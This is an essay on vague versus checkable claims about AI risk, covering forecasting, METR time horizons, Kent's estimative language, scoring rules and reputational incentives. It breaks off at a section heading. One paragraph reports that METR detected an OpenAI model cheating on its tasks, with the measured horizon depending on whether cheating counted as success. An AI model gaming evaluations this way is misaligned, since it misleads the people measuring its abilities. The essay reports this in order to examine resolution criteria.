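# Vague and checkable claims about AI risk: incentives, forecasts, bets and tests

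## What makes a claim about AI checkable

Public argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly about the future. Researchers warn of accidents, misuse or a loss of human control, company executives promise cures and growth, and sceptics expect disappointment. A claim about the future is checkable when it specifies what to look for, by when, and how to judge whether it came true. Many public claims about AI specify none of these, so the people who made them can say they were right whatever happens.

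People disagree about why speakers make such vague claims about AI. Speakers may benefit from vagueness because nobody can show that they were wrong. The future of AI may also be so uncertain that an honest person can't say anything more precise. Or the incentives could favor the opposite of vagueness, with bold and careless predictions getting the attention. Judging between these explanations first requires a way to distinguish vague claims from precise ones.

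### Tightening a loose sentence

The claim "AI could soon pose serious dangers" can't be checked, because no course of events would count against it. A worried researcher, a relaxed regulator and a company's lawyer could all agree with it. If ten years passed quietly, a defender could still say that the danger was real but people were lucky, or that "soon" meant longer than ten years. The word "could" weakens the claim further, because a danger is already only a possible harm.

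Suppose the speaker specifies a power cut: "An AI system acting without a person's instructions could soon cut off electricity to a million people." Engineers can now ask how that would happen, and critics can call it far-fetched. But the claim still can't be checked against events, because "soon" sets no deadline.

Adding a date makes a claim checkable only if "could" is also replaced. The claim that an outage "could happen before 2029" can't be proved wrong, even if 2029 arrives without one. "Will happen before 2029" can be, but few people who worry about such an outage believe that it *will* come by then. They think it is more likely than other people suppose. They need to replace "could" with a number, such as a 10% chance. A single outcome can't refute that estimate, but it can be tested in other ways. A colleague who puts the chance at 1% can see how much they disagree and may offer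 a bet. If the outage happens, the speaker can't claim to have predicted that it would. The estimate also has to be consistent with the speaker's other estimates, so nobody can coherently give 10% by 2029 and 5% by 2035 for the same event.

People could still disagree about whether the software acted "without a person's instructions" if an employee switched it on and went home, or whether a thirty-second power cut counts. Resolution criteria are written rules for settling a forecast question or a bet, and they can resolve such disputes in advance. Here, the rules might be that the energy regulator's report on the outage decides the answer, and that the answer is "no" if the regulator publishes nothing within a year. By accepting these rules, the speaker gives up the right to reinterpret the claim later and agrees to accept the regulator's verdict, even though it may be wrong.

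A resolvable claim specifies an event, a date, a probability and a judge, so that people who disagree about AI would accept the same verdict on it. (A flat "will" implies a probability at or near 100%.) Forecasters call this work operationalising, which means replacing a loose term with conditions that somebody can check. The resulting claim is narrower. If a warning about "serious dangers" from AI becomes a prediction about power cuts, it no longer covers engineered diseases, fraud or the other dangers the original included, so the speaker could be right about AI in general and wrong about the grid. Sceptics who predict that "the boom will fizzle out" and companies that promise to "transform science" also have to choose between a broad claim and one that could be proved wrong.

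A claim can be false without anyone being able to find out. It is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it, even when nobody has set a date or chosen a judge. "No AI system will ever cut off electricity to a million people" is falsifiable because one such outage would refute it, but it can never be confirmed, however long we wait. "One day an AI system will cut off electricity to a million people" could be confirmed by one such outage but never refuted by waiting. Undated reassurances are therefore easier to prove wrong than undated warnings. A claim is resolvable if it can be shown to be true or false by a known date, and many resolvable claims turn out to be false.

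### Measuring "powerful AI"

Most forecasts of danger depend on assumptions about how capable AI systems will become, and "powerful AI" is as vague a term as "serious dangers". One widely used substitute is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them, then runs an AI system on the same tasks several times. The system generally succeeds less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the curve predicts the system will succeed half the time. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

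The 50% and 80% time horizons come from the same curve. In the formula that METR (2026) gives, the horizon for a success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β expresses how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.8 this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, records that on METR's original task set, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%. A claim about "the time horizon" that leaves out the success rate can therefore be off by a factor of five.

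METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses several other misreadings of the number. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it completes several times faster than a person would, so the horizon is not how long the system works. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of task matters even more. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times lower than those for software.

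A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has all four parts. On 14 January 2026 she predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would reach on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that her median was 24 hours, and that she gave a one-in-five chance to anything below about 15 hours and the same to anything above about 40. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about five hours. By early March METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra declared her forecast much too conservative, which she could do only because she had written down numbers.

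Even so, problems with METR's measurements made her forecast harder to check. Two weeks after she made it, METR (2026) introduced a larger task set, which raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and cut those for two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range between her low and high figures. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and her median was above that limit.

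In June, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to a July 2026 report by the technology news site eWeek. Counting cheating as failure puts the model below the low figure in Cotra's forecast, and counting it as success puts it far above her high one, even though the two readings differ only in their resolution criteria.

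On 20 November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing coverage in The Information, reports that the new task set includes much longer tasks and that the latest models now finish work that takes a person about a week. A forecast from January that did not say which task set would settle it is now open to dispute between its author and her critics.

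A precise unit may still not measure progress consistently. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks which take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold rise. Two people can agree on whether a claim about time horizons came true and still disagree about how much progress that represents.

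### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

Sherman Kent, whom the CIA credits with founding intelligence analysis as a profession, described the classic case of a claim that lacked only a probability in a 1964 essay in the agency's classified journal. In March 1951, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate of whether the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. They concluded that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility". The estimate specified an event and a date, and it would have been easy to tell whether an invasion had taken place, but it didn't state how likely one was.

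A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked what odds the phrase stood for. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering that he put them at around 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the chairman, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the Board of National Estimates, who had agreed the text together, what odds they had had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. This was the Board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether its members had spent five months agreeing only on words.

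He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that matched phrases to odds. Their first attempt started from eleven phrases and failed because the distinctions were too fine for the evidence to support or for readers to follow, so they started the second from the numbers instead.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
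| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

By this table, Kent's own 65% would be "probable" and the lowest figure on the Board "probably not". The table has no row for "possible", which Kent wanted to keep, without adjectives, for important matters whose chances nobody could estimate. He listed "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms. On his reading, someone who says "AI could soon pose serious dangers" is neither certain of the danger nor ruling it out.

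Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" resisted. One thought he was using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision. The poets also had a better argument, which Kent conceded and deplored, that many readers are poets themselves and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer states it. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, partly supports them. It found general agreement on "probable" and its near equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. In a later note on the essay, the CIA says that Kent's efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail". A number such as 65% avoids the poets' objection about meaning because it leaves little room for interpretation, but it doesn't show that the estimate was well founded.

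### Scoring a series of forecasts

No one invaded Yugoslavia in 1951, and in January 1952 the agencies were still working on *Probable Developments in Yugoslavia and the Likelihood of Attack Upon Yugoslavia* (1952). That one outcome can't show whether Kent's 65% estimate was wrong, because events with a 65% chance fail to happen about a third of the time. A single result can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, so a fair test of anything in between requires a series of forecasts and their outcomes.

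The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. If one of ten events happens, forecasting 10% each time gives an average score of 0.09. Forecasting 0% each time gives 0.10, because the single miss scores 1, and forecasting 40% gives 0.18.

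If the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p, the expected squared gap is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters who want a good score do best by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Nguyen and Fithian use a set of proper rules to decide which statistical curve best predicts whether an AI system will complete a task.

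Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely will occur. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without showing which events are more likely. If ten of twenty events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). Another forecaster gives a 90% chance to ten events, nine of which happen, and a 10% chance to the other ten, one of which happens. She is just as well calibrated, but her score is 0.09 because she also separated the likely events from the unlikely ones.

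For Yugoslavia, the Board member whose estimate was 20% would have scored 0.04, and the one whose estimate was 80% would have scored 0.64. The difference on a single estimate is little evidence of who had the better judgment. Scores from twenty-nine numerical estimates might have provided some evidence, though for very rare events even a long record can be inconclusive. The phrase "serious possibility" could not be scored, and members at both ends of the range could have cited the same sentence as proof that they had been right.

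### Reputational insurance

Kent suspected that analysts facing a difficult but not impossible estimate reach "consciously or subconsciously" for a phrase like this, which seems definite but "absolves us completely of the responsibility". Such wording can be called reputational insurance, because it protects the speaker's reputation whatever happens but tells the listener less. That a speaker chose the words for this reason is a hypothesis, which the wording alone cannot prove.

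Kent's essay shows why the wording of a vague claim doesn't reveal the motive behind it. He recommended a bare "possible" for matters that couldn't be estimated, but a cautious careerist would pick the same word. Some vagueness came from the customers, who would not accept "it is impossible to estimate" and threatened to take their question to people who knew less. In the Yugoslav case, each member of the Board had odds in mind, so ignorance doesn't fully explain their loose phrase. But the phrase may not have shielded anyone in particular. It may just have been the only wording that members who put the odds at 20% and members who put them at 80% could both approve. To tell these motives apart, an observer needs other evidence, such as the number the same speaker gives in private or how the speaker responds to an offer to bet.

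## The view that vague claims protect reputations

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years getting political experts to state the kind of odds that Sherman Kent's colleagues had left out of their estimate. In the 1980s he had heard leading authorities on the Soviet Union contradict one another with complete assurance, and no argument seemed to change their minds. He recruited 284 specialists, who averaged more than 12 years' experience in their fields, and asked them for the probabilities of specific events. The questions included the stability of multi-ethnic states, the growth of emerging markets and the risk of war between countries, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a later summary by Tetlock and colleagues.

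That summary counts about 29,000 predictions, while CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) counts 82,361. Both figures probably describe the same data, because a typical question had three possible outcomes, each needing its own probability. Tetlock published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts did badly, but Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* points out that other people did worse and that simple algorithms beat them all. Tetlock described the major finding as serious overconfidence in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

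Tetlock also compared accuracy with fame, and found that the experts whom the media consulted most tended to be the most overconfident. This is some evidence against the idea that experts get ahead by being vague, since the famous ones had claimed too much. But it also suggests that inaccuracy had done them little harm, because nobody had tracked their accuracy before Tetlock.

When their forecasts failed, many of the experts Tetlock studied explained the failure away. Some said the conditions their forecast assumed had never come about, or that a shock from outside politics had intervened. Others said they had been almost right, or wrong only about the timing. Experts who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union, for example, could argue that the hard-liners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Tetlock had asked some experts beforehand how far they would change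 their minds if a forecast failed, and he called these commitments reputational bets. Those who lost generally changed their minds much less than they had said they would.

Tetlock's experts needed excuses because they had given him a probability and a date. Someone who says that AI "could soon pose serious dangers" gives neither, and so will never need an excuse. People who think vague claims protect reputations believe that speakers know this, or at least learn it by watching what happens to more exact colleagues.

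Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner came close to this view in *Superforecasting* (2015), a book about people with unusually good forecasting records. They give the example of an open letter from November 2010 in which economists and commentators told the chairman of the US Federal Reserve that his bond purchases risked "currency debasement and inflation". The letter didn't say how much inflation or by when, so signatories could still say it was coming after it had stayed low for years. Tetlock and Gardner also describe how listeners punish forecasters for giving numbers. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, many people mistakenly conclude that the forecast was wrong. A forecaster who says "a fair chance" can claim to have been right whether or not it rains.

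### When a precise claim is worth the risk

Suppose a speaker gains 1 point of reputation if a precise claim turns out right and loses 3 if it turns out wrong, but gains 0.2 from a vague claim either way. These numbers are invented, but they are reasonable if people remember an embarrassing error for longer than a success. A speaker who will be right with probability p expects to gain p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, from the precise claim. This is more than 0.2 only if p is above 80%. A researcher who is 70% sure of something therefore protects their reputation better by being vague, even though a 70% forecast could be useful to other people.

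Many errors go unnoticed. If listeners notice one error in five and the rest carry no penalty, the average penalty for an error falls from 3 to 0.6. The precise claim is then worth p − 0.6(1 − p), which is more than the vague claim is worth when p is above 50%. In general, if a noticed error carries a penalty of L, listeners notice a share n of errors, and a vague claim is worth v, the precise claim is worth more when p is above (v + nL)/(1 + nL).

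Closer scrutiny of errors therefore makes precision less attractive. Critics who search old predictions for mistakes may encourage speakers to be vague, unless they also give credit for correct ones. In the second example, listeners notice every success. If they notice only one success in five as well, the bar rises to 100% and a precise claim never beats a vague one.

The model treats every claim as either right or wrong, which fits few claims about AI risk. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of disaster within ten years. If listeners would treat ten years without a disaster as a failed forecast, her expected payoff is 4 × 0.1 − 3, or −2.6. If listeners understand probabilities, she may lose nothing.

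The model also leaves out that listeners may come to see vagueness as evasion over time, which would lower v and give speakers more reason to be exact. Some speakers care more about being useful than about their standing, and will give a number even when doing so is against their own interests. Finally, the model assumes that every correct claim earns the same reward, and only once the outcome is known, but bold predictions can win attention as soon as they are made.

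### Experts who want to look competent

*Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen 2002) models an expert who receives private evidence about the world and reports on it to a rational evaluator, who knows that the expert wants to impress her. The expert can freely report anything but can't prove it, which economists call "cheap talk". The evaluator later sees what happened, compares it with the report and revises her opinion of the expert's ability.

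Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *Reputational cheap talk* that, in general, an expert in this position can credibly pass on only part of what he knows. If the evaluator took every report at face value, the expert would report whatever evidence a well-informed person would be most likely to have, which is rarely the evidence he actually has. In one case they analyse, he shades his report towards what everyone already believes. A rational evaluator expects the shading and stops trusting fine distinctions. In the setting they study most closely, the expert can credibly send at most two distinct messages, so he can convey the direction of his evidence but not its strength.

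If this theory describes AI researchers, the public can learn from them whether the evidence has become more or less worrying, but should not believe any extra detail that an exact figure provides. This is a reason to make coarse claims, but coarse claims such as "The risk will be higher next year" can still be checkable. In the model, the evaluator always finds out the truth, but an undated warning prevents that.

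Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, model an expert whose advice affects how much the audience finds out. In one of their examples, a critic who admires a film by a little-known director may pan it anyway, because if few people see it, few will learn that she was wrong. They also find that a better reputation can make an expert less credible, because a famous critic's bad review keeps more people away, so fewer find out whether she was right. Similarly, if a company takes advice not to release an AI system, nobody observes what the system would have done, which may suit an adviser who cares mainly about reputation.

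Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the pull towards received opinion in a laboratory. Each ball had a coloured shell, which the "expert" could see, and a hidden core, which stood for the truth. The ball had an equal chance of coming from an urn in which shell and core always matched or from one in which the shell gave no clue to the core. The expert reported a colour, and an evaluator then estimated how likely it was that the ball had come from the first urn. The higher the estimate, the more the expert earned.

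In one version, six in ten balls had blue cores. Across the two urns, six of the nine balls with orange shells also had orange cores, so an expert who saw orange had good reason to say so. In the other version, eight in ten balls had blue cores, and only three of the seven with orange shells had orange cores, so an expert who saw orange could expect to look better by saying blue. Players misreported often in both versions, but more often in the second. By analogy, experts should distort their reports more on questions where opinion already leans heavily one way than on questions that are wide open. Much about the future of AI is wide open, so this kind of pressure may explain less of what AI experts say than it first appears to.

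Concern for reputation can also make experts less cautious. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) models a setting where competent experts can answer some questions, nobody can answer others, and incompetent experts know nothing. Admitting ignorance makes an expert look incompetent, so experts who don't know the answer guess. Checking their guesses against events is never enough to stop them. Checking whether the question could be answered at all can stop them, because only competent experts can tell. A listener in this model would treat an empty answer as an admission of ignorance. Vagueness protects a reputation only when listeners don't recognize it, or can't tell whether a better expert would have said more. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) also describes incentives that lead economists and other researchers to report their findings with too much certainty.

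### When the unlikely event happens

Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2018) tested how people react to a failed forecast in *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*. They told 291 people that a volcanologist had called it "unlikely" that lava would travel 3.5 kilometres, had given it a "20% likelihood", or had used both expressions. They then said that the lava had gone further. The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, most with "unlikely" alone and least with "20%" alone. The format accounted for about 8% of the variation in lost credibility and 22% of the variation in how correct people thought the forecast had been.

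A second experiment, with 243 people and a fire or flood instead of a volcano, gave much the same result. A range of "10–30%" protected the expert's reputation as well as "20%" did. In a third experiment, with 246 people, narrowing the range to "15–25%" made no significant difference. The wording barely affected what participants said they would do about evacuation or insurance. Still, these results count against the simplest version of the view that vague claims protect reputations, since speakers who gave numbers were judged more favorably after a miss.

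Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, repeated the comparison with a financial adviser's forecast about a share price, and added cases where the forecast proved right. When the "unlikely" rise happened, the adviser who had given a number kept more credibility, by 0.96 standard deviations in an experiment with 258 people and 0.80 in another with 601. When the rise did not happen, the adviser who had said "unlikely" had more credibility, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations in the same two experiments. For forecasts of high probability, using words or numbers made no difference.

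Speakers have to choose their words before they know the outcome, and events that a well-calibrated speaker gives a 20% chance fail to happen four times in five. Weighting the first experiment's effects by those odds gives 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.96, an average advantage of about 0.45 standard deviations for saying "unlikely" rather than "20%". The same calculation for the second experiment, which used 25%, gives about 0.15. These figures are rough, because they combine effects measured on different groups of people, but they reverse the practical advice. A forecaster is better off having given a number if the improbable event occurs, but it usually doesn't, and then she is better off having said "unlikely".

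Collins and Mandel's explanation is that people hear advice in the words. "Unlikely" points away from the event and sounds like a recommendation not to invest, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to the possibility of a rise. A speaker gains when the outcome is the one the wording pointed towards. Jenkins and Harris (2018) tested this on 436 people in a poster, *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, by comparing phrases with similar meanings but opposite directions, such as "doubtful" and "a small chance". When a flood occurred, people judged "doubtful" less correct, but speakers who used it lost no more credibility than those who said "a small chance". The direction of the wording affected credibility only with phrases for high probabilities. In their 2020 journal article, Jenkins and Harris report that wording that pointed away from the outcome hurt speakers even when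 that outcome was the more probable one.

In all these studies, participants saw whether the event happened. None compared a dated forecast with an open-ended claim that something "could" happen, which is the comparison that matters most for AI.

### What listeners think before the outcome

Most claims about AI catastrophe have no outcome yet, so first impressions also matter, and low numbers make poor ones. Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023), in *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, showed 389 policymakers two statements about future warming, one given a 5% chance and the other a 95% chance. The policymakers found the 5% statement 0.28 standard deviations less credible. The gap was 0.26 among 308 judges and lawyers, and 0.59 among 201 doctors who read about a medical treatment. A researcher who believes that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe might reasonably fear that stating the figure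 will weaken her warning. The study compared low numbers only with high ones, so it doesn't show that she would be more credible if she used words instead.

Other evidence suggests that vagueness can reduce trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two studies in which simply saying that a figure was uncertain made the information seem less trustworthy than giving a numerical range did. It also reduced trust in the source in only one of the studies. Jenkins and colleagues cite earlier work in which patients trusted a doctor more when the doctor put a risk in numbers. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review, adds that people often mistake confidence for expertise, but that a confident speaker's advantage backfires once listeners can see how accurate the speaker was.

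Admitting uncertainty may harm speakers less than they fear. Stedtnitz and colleagues surveyed 2,165 people about COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020 and found that governments lost little by being open about uncertainty. In an experiment with 800 people, reported in *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues found that a health authority lost less trust when the science changed if it had already communicated uncertainty. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that listeners who think reflectively rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones.

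A speaker who only wanted to be trusted would often do well to give a numerical range. If so, many people who speak vaguely about AI are misjudging their own interests or have another reason to be vague. They may also be speaking to one person, such as an employer, whose reaction a survey of the public wouldn't measure.

### Researchers, company staff and commentators

An academic researcher gains little from a correct public forecast, because hiring and promotion depend mostly on papers. Colleagues in the same field are the most likely to notice a mistake, and their opinion matters most to the researcher's career. If being right earns 0.5 instead of 1 and an error still loses 3, a precise claim is worth making only when its chance of being right is above 91%. Backus and Little observe that concern for reputation seems to make many academics deliberately cautious. But fellow specialists can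 also recognise a question that nobody can answer, so saying "I don't know" to them harms an academic's reputation less than saying it to a client harms a consultant's. The pressure to be vague should be strongest when researchers speak to the public while their colleagues listen.

When company staff make a correct claim, part of the reward goes to their employer, while a mistake can upset investors, embarrass managers or create legal trouble. If the penalty for an error is 10, they need to be about 93% confident before making a claim. Employees who warn about their own company's product take a further risk, because the warning may be as unwelcome if it proves correct as if it proves wrong. The model implies very cautious wording across the whole industry, yet several company leaders have put dates on extraordinary predictions. For them, either the attention from a bold claim must outweigh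 the damage from missing the date, or they must think that nobody will hold them to it.

Commentators depend on having an audience, and few of their readers keep a record of what they claim. If readers notice only one error in five, commentators need just 50% confidence to make a precise claim, which fits Tetlock's finding about famous experts. When commentators are vague, it may be because readers enjoy a vague column almost as much as an exact one. If a vague column therefore earns 0.6, the confidence needed for a precise claim rises back to 75%, even with very little scrutiny.

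Sceptics face these incentives too. A sceptic who says that no AI system will ever perform a particular task takes a serious risk, because enthusiasts will pass around the first demonstration that refutes the claim. Saying that AI will never "really" understand anything is much safer, since the speaker can raise the standard for real understanding after each new result. For people who warn of catastrophe, demonstrations are less of a risk than naming a date that may pass without one.

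### The fear of crying wolf

Critics accuse people who worry about AI of raising false alarms, like the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable who did it so often that nobody came when the wolf appeared. At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount warnings about AI because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended.

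A dated warning invites this charge even when it is reasonable. Someone who gives a 10% chance of disaster by 2030 expects to see no disaster nine times out of ten, but some listeners will count each year without one as evidence against her. Jenkins and Harris's results suggest that this happens because "a small chance of disaster" directs attention to the disaster, so its absence feels like a miss. Reassurance carries much less risk. On the same 10% estimate, a sceptic who predicts no disaster by 2030 can expect 4 × 0.9 − 3, or 0.6, while the person who warned can expect −2.6. Even if they hold identical beliefs about AI, the sceptic has a reason to name a date and the person giving the warning has a reason not to.

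A warning can also lead people to prevent the harm that would have shown it was right. Before 2000, programmers warned that software that stored years as two digits would fail, and governments and companies spent heavily on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people now remember the warning as a false alarm. If AI companies add safeguards in response to a warning, observers will find it just as hard to tell whether the safeguards prevented an accident or none would have happened anyway.

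People who defend AI-safety advocates reply that critics often confuse calls for regulation with predictions of disaster. Somebody can want a smoke alarm without expecting a fire, and proposing to regulate models above a certain size is not a forecast that those models will cause a catastrophe. This is a fair answer to many of the accusations, but it is a weaker defense of a speaker who uses the language of imminent danger to win support for a precaution and later points out that they never made a prediction.

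The charge also falls on people who didn't make the claim. If one activist predicts something by a given year and it doesn't happen, journalists may hold the failed prediction against researchers who never agreed with it, so a movement has reason to discourage its members from naming dates. At least one writer in the AI-safety community has advised allies to put less effort into forecasting when transformative AI will arrive, partly because making fewer and less specific forecasts would leave them less open to the charge. The writer accepted that the charge would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity had not appeared within ten years.

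### What would show the motive

Such open advice is direct evidence of a reputational motive, but only for the person who gives it. For anyone else, an observer has to look for vagueness that changes with the speaker's exposure while the question stays equally hard. If a researcher gives a 15% estimate in an anonymous survey and a week later tells a newspaper only that there are "real risks", ignorance can't explain the newspaper quote. An employee who starts giving numbers soon after leaving a company provides similar evidence, although she may also have learned something in the meantime or become free to speak. Someone who is exact about rival companies' systems but vague about her own employer's probably isn't vague for lack of knowledge.

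A speaker who is vague because she is uncertain should behave differently from one who is protecting her reputation. She would be just as hesitant in private, would give a wide range if asked for one, and could describe observations that would change her mind. She would also be more definite about next year than about 2040, whoever was listening.

An experiment could separate the two explanations better than anecdotes can. Researchers could ask a large group of experts the same questions about AI, telling a random half that their answers would be published under their names and keeping the rest anonymous. Because the groups were assigned at random, vaguer answers from the named experts would show that exposure caused the vagueness. Both groups would need the option to answer "I can't put a number on this", since a form that accepts only percentages would hide the behaviour being studied.

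## The view that vague claims reflect real uncertainty

Some people who decline to put a number on AI catastrophe believe that any number would be invented, and they would say the same in an anonymous survey as in a newspaper. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the most developed case for this position. It examines estimates of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a forecaster announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for evidence before taking it seriously. They think people have forgotten to do this in the debate about AI.

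Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for forecasts is partly political. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, owes those people a justification they could accept. A forecaster's probability provides that justification only if the forecaster can explain it. They say a forecaster could do this by counting similar past events, deducing the probability from a theory or appealing to good judgment, and that none of these works for extinction from AI. They don't object to such forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies.

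### Past cases, theories and guesses

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group takes some judgment, but for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. Political events are harder to classify. No country had left the euro by 2015, when Greece seemed close to doing so, yet Philip Tetlock argued that forecasters could still learn from failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties and forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

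A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computation a human brain performs and assume that a human-level system needs roughly as much. Both steps are much less certain. Even if they were right, they would only help predict when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

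Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among superforecasters, people with records of high accuracy, was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how things would go wrong.

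They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that a high estimate seems to have become a sign of commitment among people who work on AI safety. They set aside reasons forecasters might guess too low, because they think advocates of restrictions carry the burden of proof. That may be fair in a debate about restrictions, but it means their essay can't establish whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

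### Why scores barely punish exaggerated risks

A forecaster who can't explain a hunch might still have a track record good enough to justify trust. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for elections and wars, but argue that a track record is almost no evidence of how well someone estimates the probability of rare disasters.

The Brier score shows why, since squaring a small gap makes it tiny. If the true chance of a disaster is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, her expected score is worse by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Saying 60% about an event with a true chance of 50% worsens the expected score by 0.01, more than 120 times as much. She could therefore exaggerate every rare danger tenfold and still outscore a rival who gets those dangers exactly right but is slightly worse at ordinary political questions.

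Narayanan and Kapoor take this further with two imaginary forecasters, who answer different sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always states the true probability. The other does too, but never goes below 1%. An evaluator using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, the evaluator would need about a hundred million. If the minimum forecast is ε instead of 1%, the required number grows roughly as 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic one.

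They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks. That conclusion is too strong, because their enormous numbers depend on a set-up in which only one question in a hundred is about a rare event and the two forecasters never answer the same question. Suppose instead that both forecast the same thousand independent events, each with a true chance of 0.1%, and that one says 0.1% every time and the other 1%. The lower forecast scores better if five or fewer of the events happen, which has a probability of about 99.9%. If the true chance were 1%, the higher forecast would score better about 93% of the time. An evaluator can therefore catch exaggeration where there are many separate rare events, such as small insurance claims. There aren't a thousand such cases for human extinction, and skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to it.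 The problem is again the missing reference class, which better scoring can't provide.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They say a forecaster with a wide range of plausible values should therefore choose one near the top. Their footnote says more accurately that the scoring rule rewards her for reporting the average of her range. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, she should report about 5%. That is the probability she assigns to the disaster after accounting for her doubts, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration. But another forecaster might also report 5% after studying plenty of good data, and readers couldn't tell from the number alone that the two estimates rest on different evidence. An honest forecaster therefore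 has reason to give her range and evidence too.

### Whether a decision needs a number anyway

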